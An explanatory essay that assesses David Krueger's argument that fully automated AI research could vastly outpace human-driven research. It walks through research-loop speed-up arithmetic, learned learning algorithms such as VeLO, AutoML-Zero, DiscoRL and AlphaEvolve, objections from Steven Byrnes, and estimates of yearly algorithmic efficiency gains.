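# Fully automated AI research as the upper limit on the speed of AI progress, and the human bottleneck in experiments

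## The claim and the terms it uses

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. Most AI research consists of experiments. A researcher has an idea for training a model differently, changes some code, trains a model, looks at how well it does and picks the next thing to try. For most of the field's history, people did everything except the training itself, which ran on computers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on the subject, the leading AI companies were already using their own models for some of the work people had done, especially coding. The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off as machines took over more of the work.

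In 2021, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, made the case for a very large acceleration in a comment of a few sentences on the web forum LessWrong. He argued that machines will find much better learning algorithms than people can design. He wrote that the limit to keep in mind is research with no people in it, which could "easily" go many orders of magnitude faster, because people currently have to enter by hand which experiment to run. The argument combines several different claims, although it is easy to grasp and sounds right at first.

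### The thread

Krueger was replying to "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", a thought experiment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts of AI development. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so Kokotajlo was asking what people could build with a trillion times more computing power. He gave five tentative answers: a hugely enlarged AlphaStar (DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II), a hugely enlarged GPT (OpenAI's language model), a scaled-down rerun of evolution, engineering by mass simulation, and a rough emulation of the brain.

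Krueger, who said he had read only the prompt, worried that readers would think of nothing but bigger neural networks. He said so much computing power could also be used to search for better algorithms, for example through meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, or neural architecture search, in which a program looks for good network layouts. He thought this would be more productive than building bigger networks, and that it might lead to something like recursive self-improvement even if today's kind of network turned out to be a dead end.

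Kokotajlo was interested and asked for examples of such methods already at work, a sketch of what they would become with twelve more orders of magnitude, and an argument for why the result would be powerful. Krueger pointed to the existing literature for the examples and skipped the sketch. The comment answers only the last request, so it argues that an approach would be powerful without describing any machine that would have that power. It is worth examining because Krueger knows the field, though it would be unfair to read it as a worked-out forecast. Krueger, whose forum account was previously named capybaralet, is now an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

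### Four steps

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Learned features beat engineered features.
2. By analogy, learned learning algorithms will beat engineered learning algorithms, and by a lot.
3. The limiting case of this development is fully automated research.
4. Fully automated research would be many orders of magnitude faster than research with people in it, since people are slow at entering experiments.

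In the first step, a feature is a property that a program extracts from raw data and bases its decisions on, such as the edges in a photograph. This step has already happened, and hardly anyone disputes it. Clune (2019) describes it for computer vision in *AI-GAs*, the paper that Krueger recommended to Kokotajlo. Researchers first tried to program whole vision systems by hand, and failed. They then designed the features by hand and let a learning algorithm work out how to combine them. From about 2012 they had enough data and computing power to let the system learn its features too, and it performed better and transferred more easily to new tasks. The same change happened in speech recognition and translation.

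The second step rests on an analogy already common among researchers in the area. A learning algorithm is the rule by which a model changes in response to data. A learned learning algorithm is a rule found by optimisation or search instead of being designed by a person, as is usual. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, opened by observing that the field had moved to learned features with great success but still designed its optimisation algorithms by hand. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) opened in much the same way four years later, which may be a reason for caution. The largest attempt has not settled the matter. *VeLO* (2022) predicted that learned algorithms would replace every hand-designed part of the machine-learning pipeline, but Gouk and Hospedales independently tested its learned optimiser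 and found it neither faster than its competitors nor reliably better.

Krueger's version makes a stronger claim than the earlier ones. He wrote that taking the analogy seriously suggests a large gap in performance, a "quantitative step-change". Clune's history shows that learned methods beat hand-built ones in vision and several other fields, but it gives no reason to expect the same margin when a system learns a training rule instead of an edge detector. Clune was also more guarded. He thought the learned route was more likely than the hand-built one to reach general AI first, but said that he was highly uncertain and that either could.

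The first two steps of the argument are about how good an algorithm a machine could find, and the last two are about how quickly the search goes. Evidence for one half is not evidence for the other. A search might find a training rule far better than anything people have designed but take ten years to do it. An automated laboratory might also run experiments a thousand times faster than a human one and find nothing of note, if there was little left to find. Krueger gave that last possibility about 15 percent, off the top of his head.

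The idea that meta-learning is already automated research on a small scale connects the two halves of the claim. Kirsch (2025) defends this view explicitly in *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis with Clune on its examining committee. In ordinary machine learning, a human researcher improves the learning algorithm after seeing how the trained system performs, whereas in meta-learning an automated process does this. If this automation is taken far enough, no work remains for the researcher.

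Kirsch also writes that most meta-learning systems learn to adapt quickly to problems that resemble the ones they trained on, and that this "does not automate AI research itself". To replace the algorithms that researchers design, a learned algorithm has to work, as they do, on problems very different from those it was trained on. Learning algorithms are also only one of the things that researchers produce. Clune's programme has three parts: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which the system learns. He thought the third was the hardest and noted that very few people had worked on it.

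"Automated research" has a further ambiguity, which Krueger had little reason to notice in 2021. It can mean an optimisation process that adjusts a learning algorithm directly, or an AI system that does what a scientist does. Kirsch's thesis begins with the first and ends with the second, with language models that propose hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results. The fourth step applies to both, since neither has to wait for a person.

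Toner and colleagues define full automation as a process that AI systems drive entirely. In fully automated research, AI systems do every step, including choosing the questions, and they meet the strict condition of needing no person.

### Once round the research loop

The research loop is the cycle of choosing an experiment, specifying it, running it, reading the result and choosing the next. One example is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small open-source project that trains a small language model on a single graphics chip in runs that always last five minutes. After each run, the program computes one score, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A lower score is better.

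Suppose first that a person runs it. She wonders whether a deeper model would do better in the same five minutes. A deeper model can capture more, but each training step takes longer, so it gets through less text. She changes the depth in the training file from eight layers to ten and starts the run. The chip trains the model for five minutes, and the program reports the score. If the score is lower than the previous best, she keeps the change; otherwise she undoes it. Then she thinks of something else to try.

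She chooses what to try, makes the edit, launches the run, reads the result and decides what to conclude, while the machine does the training and scoring. Reading a result takes more judgement than glancing at one number. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for people who tune models, describes the same cycle of picking a goal for the round, designing and running the experiments, and learning from them. It also warns against adopting a change because of one lucky configuration.

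In Karpathy's project, a person writes a page of instructions in ordinary prose, and an AI agent then runs the experiments. The agent edits the training file, starts the run, reads the score, keeps or discards the change, and repeats the process while the person sleeps. Karpathy puts the rate at about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

This is still not fully automated research by the strict definition. A person set the goal of a lower score on this text within five minutes, and the agent may not change the file that prepares the data and does the scoring. The agent has taken over entering experiments, which Krueger complains about in the comment, but it does not choose the research question.

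Research at an AI company also involves much that this simplified picture leaves out. Toner and colleagues cite a small study of AI researchers and engineers that sorted their work into six categories: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. They add that scientists also decide which ideas deserve computing power, and that engineers watch runs to make sure they don't crash. "Manually inputting information about what experiment to run" describes only some of this work.

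### Turn time, run time and two kinds of speed-up

Two quantities fix how long the loop takes. Turn time is the time that a person or an AI agent takes between seeing one result and starting the next experiment. Run time is the time that the experiment itself takes on the chips. The loop speed-up is how many times faster one loop completes than it did with a person in it. If the experiments follow one another and the run time stays as it was, then

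loop speed-up = (human turn time + run time) ÷ (machine turn time + run time).

Take the five-minute run, and let the researcher need ten minutes to think and make her edit. Her loop takes fifteen minutes. An agent that needed no time at all would take five, a speed-up of three. (Karpathy's 12 experiments an hour is just this ideal case, sixty minutes divided by five. It leaves out the start-up of each run and the agent's own turn time.)

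If she starts a run at eleven at night and reads the result at seven, her loop takes eight hours, and the agent could complete 96 loops in that time. The difference is nearly two orders of magnitude, almost entirely because people sleep. She could have queued 96 experiments before going to bed, but then she couldn't have chosen each one based on the result of the one before.

If the run takes a whole day and the researcher needs ten minutes between runs, removing her makes the loop less than one percent faster. With the run time fixed, the speed-up cannot exceed one plus the ratio of human turn time to run time. So Krueger's "many orders of magnitude" requires either people who take far longer than their experiments, or experiments that also get much shorter.

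He did not say how many orders of magnitude he meant. Three would be a factor of a thousand, enough to fit a year's worth of loops into less than nine hours. The loop with the five-minute experiment could speed up that much only if the researcher had been spending about three and a half days on each turn. Some research questions take people that long or longer, but editing a line of code doesn't.

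The quantity most people care about is the progress speed-up, which is how many times faster AI capability or efficiency improves per calendar year than on the earlier trend. It can be far smaller than the loop speed-up. If a laboratory runs a hundred times as many experiments in a year but gets only three times the usual improvement, because most of the extra experiments found little or nothing, its loop speed-up is a hundred and its progress speed-up is three. Karpathy's project shows one way this can happen. The agent looks for the best model that one particular machine can train in five minutes, and a change that helps under those conditions may not help a model that trains for months. Krueger's example of the slow human typist is about the loop speed-up, though his conclusion seems to be about progress.

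### An older argument, and what the new one leaves open

The idea of machines that improve machines is much older than current meta-learning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

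Good's argument is about a designer that gets better with each round, while Krueger's fourth step needs only a designer that does not leave the chips idle. A tireless agent of fixed ability would speed up progress once, and the pace would then hold steady at the new level. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner. Krueger had mentioned recursive self-improvement earlier in the thread, but does not argue in the comment that this would happen.

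The comment leaves open whether gains compound in this way. It also leaves open what its upper limit bounds, since a limit on the speed of research does not determine how much there is to find. It assumes that people are very slow at specifying experiments. This can be checked, and the answer may well depend on whether "specifying" means typing in a setting or working out which setting is worth a week of computing. The comment also omits run time, although experiments would still have to run on hardware without a person involved.

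## How learning algorithms are themselves learned

The standard way to learn a learning algorithm is to put one training process inside another. The inner loop trains a model with a learning algorithm. The outer loop changes the algorithm according to how well that training went, and then the inner loop starts again.

### The two loops

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Each training step calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and an update rule uses the gradient to adjust the weights. The simplest rule multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. A learned rule replaces that multiplication with a more flexible function, often a second, smaller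 neural network with its own weights.

Let w stand for the model's weights, g for the gradient, and θ for the adjustable numbers inside the update rule U. The inner loop repeats this step K times:

new w = w − U(g; θ)

The outer loop looks for the best rule:

θ* = the θ that minimises the average, over tasks, of L_val(w after K steps with θ)

A task is one training problem, such as teaching a small network to recognise handwritten digits. L_val is the loss on validation data, meaning examples the model did not train on. Other targets are possible. *VeLO* lists several, and its own search minimised the training loss at the end of the run.

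A model with a single weight illustrates the two loops. Let w start at 1, let the loss be w², and let the learning rate θ be the only adjustable part of the update rule. The gradient is 2w, so each step multiplies w by (1 − 2θ). After two steps, the loss is 0.41 with a learning rate of 0.1, 0.13 with 0.2, and zero with 0.5, so the outer loop would settle on 0.5.

On a steeper task, with a loss of 4w², a learning rate of 0.5 moves the weight from 1 to −3 and then to 9, where the loss is 324. The best single rate for the two tasks together is about 0.16, which is ideal for neither. A rule that is perfect for the tasks in the search can fail disastrously on a task outside it, and this problem recurs at every scale.

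### What the search costs

Each outer step needs at least one inner training run, so the costs multiply:

cost ≈ outer steps × tasks per outer step × inner steps × cost of one inner step

Suppose a small model trains for 1,000 steps of a hundredth of a second each, so one run takes ten seconds. An outer loop of 10,000 steps, with one run in each, takes about 28 hours. If each outer step averages over 100 tasks, the search needs a million runs. A hundred chips could do them in the same 28 hours, because the tasks within one outer step can run in parallel. The outer steps must run in order, because each one starts from the rule that the previous one produced.

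For a larger model that trains for 100,000 steps of one second each, a single run takes 28 hours, and 10,000 outer steps take almost 32 years. Extra chips help only if they make each step faster. Clune wrote in 2019 that limits on computation and memory restrict how complex and how long the tasks can be, and how many outer steps a search can take.

Researchers therefore search on small tasks and hope that the rule works on big ones. The search is worth the money largely if it does. Suppose the search with a million ten-second runs finds a rule that halves the cost of training. Its users would need to do another two million small runs to earn back the cost of the search. They could also earn it back with one large run that would have cost as much as those two million without the rule, but only if the rule still works at that size.

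### Following the gradient back through training

The most direct way to improve the rule is to treat it like any other neural network and calculate how the final loss would change if each number in θ changed slightly. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this in 2016. Their learned optimiser was a tiny recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier steps. It handled each of the model's weights separately, taking in the weight's gradient and outputting a change to that weight.

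"Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent" tested a learned optimiser against four standard hand-designed ones, each with its learning rate tuned for the problem. The learned optimiser clearly outperformed them on random ten-variable functions and on a digit-recognising network with one layer of 20 units. It kept its lead when the network had twice as many units or a second layer, and when training ran for 200 steps instead of the 100 it had learned on. But it stopped working when the network used a different activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. Such a change would barely affect a hand-designed optimiser. The networks were also very small.

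The method also requires a difficult calculation, because the rule changes the weights, and the changed weights alter the gradient at the next step. Accounting for this effect exactly requires second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes as the weights change. For large models this takes a lot of computation, and the computer must also store or recompute the model's state at every step of the run. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided the second derivatives by assuming that the model's gradients do not depend on the rule.

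In the one-weight example, after two steps at a learning rate of 0.2, the shortcut gives the right direction on the gentler task but overstates the effect by a third. On the steeper task, it gives the wrong direction. The best rate there is 0.125, but the shortcut would raise the rate above 0.2 because it doesn't account for the first step overshooting.

On long runs, even exact gradients can be a poor guide to how a small change in a setting will affect the loss. If the steeper task runs for 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.24 brings the loss almost to zero, while 0.26 produces a loss with 68 digits.

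*VeLO* avoided both difficulties by searching with evolution strategies. The method nudges θ in many random directions, trains models to completion with the nudged rules, and moves θ towards the nudges that worked well. It needs no second derivatives, and the random nudges smooth over the cliffs, but each outer step needs many complete training runs.

### What four thousand chip-months bought

VeLO was the attempt to do this at full scale. In its two-level rule, a recurrent network of 512 units monitors each block of the model's weights and sets the parameters of very small networks, which update the individual weights. The researchers generated training tasks by randomly combining model types, datasets, sizes and loss functions, and favoured tasks that ran quickly. The search used between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, roughly 4,000 chip-months in all. Nobody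 has to start each new experiment by hand during such a search, so those weeks were almost entirely run time.

On 83 test tasks, each small enough to train on one chip in under an hour, VeLO trained faster than Adam, the most common hand-designed optimiser, even though Adam's learning rate was tuned. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half of the tasks, and more than sixteen times as many on 14 percent. On over 85 percent of the tasks, one VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs with a stronger hand-designed optimiser. If these results had held for large models, they would have been good early progress towards Krueger's step-change.

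The learned optimiser VeLO fell behind tuned optimisers on models above roughly 500 million weights. Almost none of the tasks in the search had used a model even 5 percent of that size. VeLO's performance also declined as training runs approached 200,000 steps, and on a language model with 8 billion weights it did worse than an untuned, hand-designed optimiser. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged body trained with VeLO learned to stand still instead of walking.

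*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation by Rezk, Antoniou, Gouk and Hospedales, notes the further inconvenience that the user has to fix the total number of training steps in advance, because VeLO uses it to calculate how much of the run remains. The evaluation found that VeLO was neither faster nor reliably better than its competitors, which casts doubt on even the small-model results. The failure on large models matters more for the economics, though, because it meant that VeLO's 4,000 chip-months of training had to be offset by savings on models that took little compute to train anyway.

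### Searching over programs

A learned rule can be a short program instead of a neural network. People can read such a program, and it takes as little compute to run as a rule that a person wrote. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for whole learning algorithms in this form. Their programs had three parts, for setting up, predicting and learning, and were built from 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as multiplying a number by a vector. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

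The search starts with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly picks a few at random, copies the best one, makes a random change to the copy and removes the oldest program. Most changes are useless. Even when programs were limited to the length and operations of a known solution, only about one random program in ten million fit a linear relationship better than an ordinary hand-written method. For some other simple problems, good programs were as rare as one in a trillion.

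When each task required different weights and the available operations included those of a small neural network, an evolutionary search produced a working version of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating gradients in such networks.

With the wider set of operations, each experiment used 10,000 processor cores for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved algorithm beat a two-layer neural network trained in the ordinary way. The best one classified 84.06 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 82.22 percent for the two-layer network. The network's designers had used as much computing power to tune it as the entire search used. The best evolved algorithm also beat the network on three other image collections, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, and it worked on inputs more than ten times as large as those in the search.

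The transfer was good at a small scale. But an experiment of that size would have taken one core about 137 years, and the gain over a textbook network was two points. The programs could not express convolution, a basic ingredient of image recognition since long before 2020, so the search could not have matched the best systems of its day. Afterwards, people also had to find which numbers in the evolved code needed retuning for a new task, an analysis that Real and colleagues describe as time-consuming.

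Architecture search, which usually keeps the learning algorithm fixed, had more practical success. Clune reports that a search algorithm produced the best-scoring network of 2019 on ImageNet, the most competitive image benchmark of the period, after years of effort by human designers. Real and colleagues note that the hardware needed for comparable searches fell from hundreds of graphics chips to one within two years.

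They attribute the drop to better search spaces, the sets of options the program chooses from, which people designed. In several comparisons, sophisticated search methods did only slightly better than picking at random from the same options, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the options rather than the search method.

### Language models that propose code

Random changes to a program are nearly always bad. A person who knows the field can make better ones, and so can a language model trained on most of the published code. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but replaces random mutation with edits proposed by Gemini, Google's language model. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score results. The system then generates variants, runs them, keeps the good ones and gives them to Gemini as material for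 the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also improved the training of AI by speeding up one of the core routines in Gemini's training by 23 percent. Google used the faster routine in its real training runs, so the gain did not have to carry over from a small test to a large application. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent, because the routine accounts for a small part of it.

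The searches needed thousands of proposals from the language model, whereas FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system of the same type, needed millions. Each proposal still has to run before the system can score it, so the formula for the total compute is the same, but with far fewer outer steps.

In 2026, researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better learning algorithms for games such as poker, in which some information is hidden from players. One family of methods for these games plays the same game many times, records how much better each alternative move would have done (its "regret"), and shifts towards moves with high regret. AlphaEvolve produced a variant that adjusts how heavily it discounts old regrets based on how unstable play has been, and that waits before it starts averaging its strategies. The variant outperformed the strongest hand-designed ones. People had invented this family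 of methods and chosen which parts of the algorithm AlphaEvolve could rewrite.

It is still unclear how the different methods compare. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained of a severe lack of comparisons in their area and ran some of their own, including one between evolution and language models that propose code. The same language model that proposes code can also write up a hypothesis or debug a failed run, so it could be part of an agent that runs whole research projects. A benchmark of update rules would not measure this advantage.

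### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

The best evidence so far for Krueger's second step comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The agent usually also learns to make useful predictions, such as how much reward it can expect from its present situation. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues tried to discover an entire update rule from data. They considered it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to concepts as basic as expected reward.

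Five years later, the group had a much stronger rule, DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe in *disco rl*, the web page for their *Nature* article. The rule is a neural network, called the meta-network, that starts out random. Many agents learn under it, each in its own environment. Besides choosing actions, the agents make extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. The meta-network determines what these predictions should become and how the agents should change their behaviour. The outer loop measures the agents' performance, calculates its gradient through the learning process, and uses it to adjust the meta-network.

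The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games and beat the existing hand-designed rules on them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, averaged over the middle half of the games, on a scale where a human player scores 1. The search used 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours, or about 90 core-months. A second version, Disco103, added two more varied collections of environments and used 2,048 cores for 60 hours. VeLO used different chips, but even the larger Disco search took less than a tenth as much compute.

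Disco57 also did well on the two collections that its search had not included, which matters because winning on the games in the search would prove little by itself. The researchers tried both versions on three further games with quite different images and controls. Across the harder benchmarks, they describe DiscoRL as either better than the best existing methods or competitive with them. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search, a setting in which VeLO had failed. The rule improved as the number and variety of environments increased. Its predictions contained information about large rewards in the near future, among other things, although nobody had designed them to.

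This is a success for learned learning algorithms, and it is more convincing than anything available when Krueger wrote. But all of the tests were in games and simulated worlds with a clear score, and people wrote both the games and the scoring. People also decided what the meta-network could observe and control, so the search could not find a rule that needed other information. The result provides little evidence about whether a similar search would find a better way to train a large language model.

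### Who designs the tasks

DiscoRL's improvement with more environments is relevant to Clune's programme of AI-generating algorithms, which aims to learn every part of an AI system, including those that people now design. The programme's first part covers architecture search, and its second covers learned learning algorithms such as VeLO and DiscoRL. Clune observed that learning the learning algorithm mostly shifts the researcher's work from designing algorithms to designing the environments in which a search can find them. For instance, VeLO's team had to build a large generator of training tasks, and the optimiser was weak on the kinds of task that the generator left out.

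The programme's third part is meant to solve this by having a program generate the environments too. Someone must then specify what makes an environment good. Clune thought it unrealistic to define intelligence and reward environments that produce more of it, because no one has a satisfactory definition and a score for general intelligence would give no guidance for most of the search. He borrowed an example from the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman. Breeding bacteria for their IQ test results would never lead to human intelligence, since every descendant would score zero until one had a mind much like a child's.

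A score can also lead the search the wrong way. Paying engineers to find ever faster ways to heat food would not have produced the microwave oven, because it required research on radar. This problem applies beyond environments, since every outer loop needs a score to improve, and people supplied the scores in all the searches above.

Clune's strongest reason for optimism was that the approach has worked once. Evolution is a simple outer loop, and it produced brains that learn extremely well. But it used what he called unfathomable amounts of computation, so his argument establishes that an outer loop can produce good learners, but not how much computation that requires.

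### Are learning algorithms like features?

One weak point in the analogy with learned features is the supply of data. A vision system learns its features from photographs, which are available online by the million and each take a fraction of a second to process. For an outer loop, each example is an entire training problem. *VeLO* points out that there is no standard or automatic way to collect these problems, and that a realistic one can take a lot of compute to run even once.

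Learned optimisers and learned feature detectors also differ in what they have to compete with. People will accept extra computation from a better feature detector because it gives better answers, but an optimiser mainly exists to save computation. A larger learned optimiser may need fewer steps, but each step takes longer, so it can still do worse than a simple hand-designed rule given the same time for more steps or more careful tuning.

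Clune expected hand-built systems to remain better in the near to middle term, as hand-designed features were before 2012. He thought fully learned systems would then overtake and "rapidly far exceed" them. DiscoRL fits the overtaking part of that prediction in one field. Evidence for the large margin that Krueger had in mind is weaker, because VeLO's factor of sixteen applied to a minority of small tasks.

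### The objection that the outer loop is too slow

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that outer loops would not do most of the designing of a powerful AI. Each outer step requires so much training, he reasoned, that the search cannot take very many steps or put much information into the design. In his view, it is good for choosing settings within a family of algorithms that people have already worked out, but poor for inventing the family.

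Picking the best of ten candidates conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, so 10,000 such choices in a row convey at most about four kilobytes. An ordinary image-recognition network learns millions of numbers from its data, which is why nobody can tell from them how it recognises a fish. Byrnes did not expect learning algorithms to become opaque in the same way.

Byrnes's main example was an evolutionary search by Co-Reyes and colleagues for a loss function in reinforcement learning. He estimated that the search contributed at most 104 bits, about as much as thirteen characters of text. To run the final algorithm, he would have had to write perhaps thousands of lines of code around it, all based on what people know about reinforcement learning. The search also rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a classic method, but this did not surprise Byrnes, because the researchers had made sure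 that their search language could express it.

DiscoRL and VeLO weaken this argument, because a search by gradient or evolution strategies adjusts all the numbers in a rule at once instead of choosing between a few candidates. The recurrent network in VeLO has about a million weights in its internal connections alone. Most of them probably do not count as design in any interesting sense, but 104 bits is no longer a fair estimate of what the search contributes. The extra predictions in DiscoRL are also close to what Byrnes thought infeasible, since the researchers had to study the agents afterwards to find out what the predictions meant. People still designed the surrounding structure of agents, rewards and gradients, as he said they would.

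Language models get around the objection in another way. AlphaEvolve's outer loop may also select only a few bits per step, but it selects from code written by a model that has learned a vast amount of human design knowledge, so the loop no longer has to supply that knowledge. It is harder to tell whether the loop can find designs that the human literature hasn't laid the groundwork for, and the poker variant doesn't settle this.

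Clune responded to concerns about computing demands by arguing that training deep networks by backpropagation also seemed to need a lot of computing power in 2010, yet was outperforming other methods two years later. More computing power could do the same for second-order gradients, which researchers have often dropped because of the computing resources they require, not because they are useless. Oh and colleagues reduced those requirements with several engineering methods, such as storing the state of the training run only at intervals and recalculating the rest when needed. With either approach, an outer step still takes at least as long as the training inside it.

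Byrnes and Clune also draw different lessons from "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which Richard Sutton argues that general methods able to use more computing power outperform methods built on human knowledge in the long run. Clune took this as support for learning the learning algorithm too. Byrnes replied that every success in the essay is a learning algorithm that a person wrote. He added that people also invented the transformer, the 2017 network design on which today's language models are based. No rule from AutoML-Zero, VeLO or DiscoRL has had a comparable effect, though DiscoRL is only about a year old.

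## What full automation bounds, and how much is left to find

AutoML-Zero, VeLO and DiscoRL each automated part of a researcher's job. Krueger treated full automation as the upper limit for such systems but did not explain why. The natural reason is that an automated researcher can build and run any meta-learning system, so its speed-up should be at least as large.

Suppose a search like VeLO's takes four weeks to find a better training rule. An automated researcher that needs a day to write the search program can have the same rule in 29 days. If it knows a quicker method, it can use that instead.

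### A ladder of automation

Research can be automated one kind of decision at a time. In each row of the table, a program takes over one more decision from people and keeps those in the rows above.

| What the program takes over | Example of a decision | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | How large the learning rate should be | Which kind of network to train |
| Architecture | How the network's layers connect | How training changes the weights |
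| Update rule | How far to move each weight after an error | What the model practises, and how to score it |
| Objective and training environments | Which games the model plays, and what counts as winning | What the research should find out |
| Choice of question | Whether to study games at all | Nothing inside the research loop |

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also treat choosing the question as part of full automation. They list more things that AI systems could then improve than the table does, including training data and "scaffolding", the software around a language model that lets it use tools or work with other models.

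The last row matters for speed. If a project takes 100 days of human work and choosing the question takes five of them, automating the other 95 can shorten the human part by at most a factor of twenty. This is a good reason to use complete automation, rather than near-complete automation, as the upper limit.

### What containment leaves open

The argument implies that full automation speeds up research at least as much as meta-learning does, but it doesn't give the size of either speed-up. If meta-learning made research 10 percent faster, containment would guarantee only that full automation makes it at least 10 percent faster. People can also build and run meta-learning systems, so access to them can't explain an automated laboratory's advantage over a human one.

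"Upper limit" is also a misleading name, because research could keep getting faster after it is fully automated. Systems of very different ability can meet the condition for full automation. Eth and Davidson's version requires AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading company. A system that can barely do this qualifies, and so does one that far surpasses every human researcher and needs a tenth of the experiments.

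An automated researcher may also fail to use the best method available. DiscoRL's outer loop adjusts a whole neural network with every gradient. An agent that instead read each result and rewrote the rule would probably be far slower at this task, and its thinking would also take up chips. It can be as fast as the narrow search only if it recognises that the task suits such a search and hands the work over to one. Even then, the day it spends writing the program adds little to a four-week search but is 144 times as long as a ten-minute one.

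Some learning needs no research loop, so a limit on the speed of research does not limit it. A language model that sees a few examples of an invented code in its prompt can often apply the code to a new word, although none of its weights change. Meta-learning can produce this ability deliberately. The outer loop trains a recurrent network, which then learns from what it observes by updating its memory. This learning takes seconds, and nobody has to specify an experiment.

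### How near are current methods to the best?

A faster search gains little if few improvements are left. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now rises tenfold a year, and automation made that progress a thousand times faster. If the best possible methods were 13 orders of magnitude more efficient than today's, an automated laboratory would reach them in under five days. If they were only three times more efficient, it would reach them in about four hours, and progress would stop after full automation had reduced the compute needed to a third.

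Krueger saw how much is left to find as an important underlying question. He thought people discussing forecasting and scaling too often tacitly assumed that deep learning had already uncovered the basic principles of efficient learning. He put the probability of that at about 15 percent. His main evidence for it was that 99 percent of published improvements don't seem to make much difference in practice or at scale.

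If current methods are close to the best possible, he reasoned, human-level AI could come sooner because it needs no fundamental breakthrough, or later because no breakthrough can speed things up. Which effect is larger depends on how much today's methods would improve with more computing power alone. If scaling would produce human-level AI in ten years, near-optimality makes arrival in ten years more likely and arrival in five less likely.

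Failed attempts to improve a method don't establish that little progress is left. The method may be the best there is, or researchers may be making small changes to a design that a different one will replace. The second has already happened in language modelling, where a standard design before the Transformer was the LSTM, a type of recurrent network. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study in which many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit, a year before the Transformer appeared.

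Some algorithms can't get much better. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), a survey of classical computer science, counts 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s, when researchers also improved 34 percent of the families already known. Both rates fell in later decades. The survey suggests that some algorithms had already reached their theoretical optimum, or that the easy improvements had run out. For sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, mathematicians can prove how many comparisons any method must make in the worst case. Nobody has a comparable proof for training a language model, so estimates of how much training can still improve have to start from past gains.

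### Estimates of the yearly gain

Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If training a model takes 100 chips for a month one year, and training an equally good one takes ten chips for a month the next, efficiency has risen tenfold.

The standard estimate is a gain of about three times a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Its method starts with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of weights and the amount of training data. It then treats both as worth more with each passing year:

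effective size = actual size × e^(growth rate × years)

The same goes for data, which has its own growth rate. Fitting the rates to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 gave a roughly 22,000-fold total improvement.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about six times a year. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and related it to training compute:

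capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of its algorithms and data. The average k was estimated at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. For the models with the best algorithms, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was a factor of nine a year.

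The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a subjectively weighted average is 60-fold. At the 60-fold rate, the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

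### Why the estimates differ

The figures partly measure different things. The three-times estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's estimate also includes post-training, the later stage that can, for example, teach a model to reason at length before answering.

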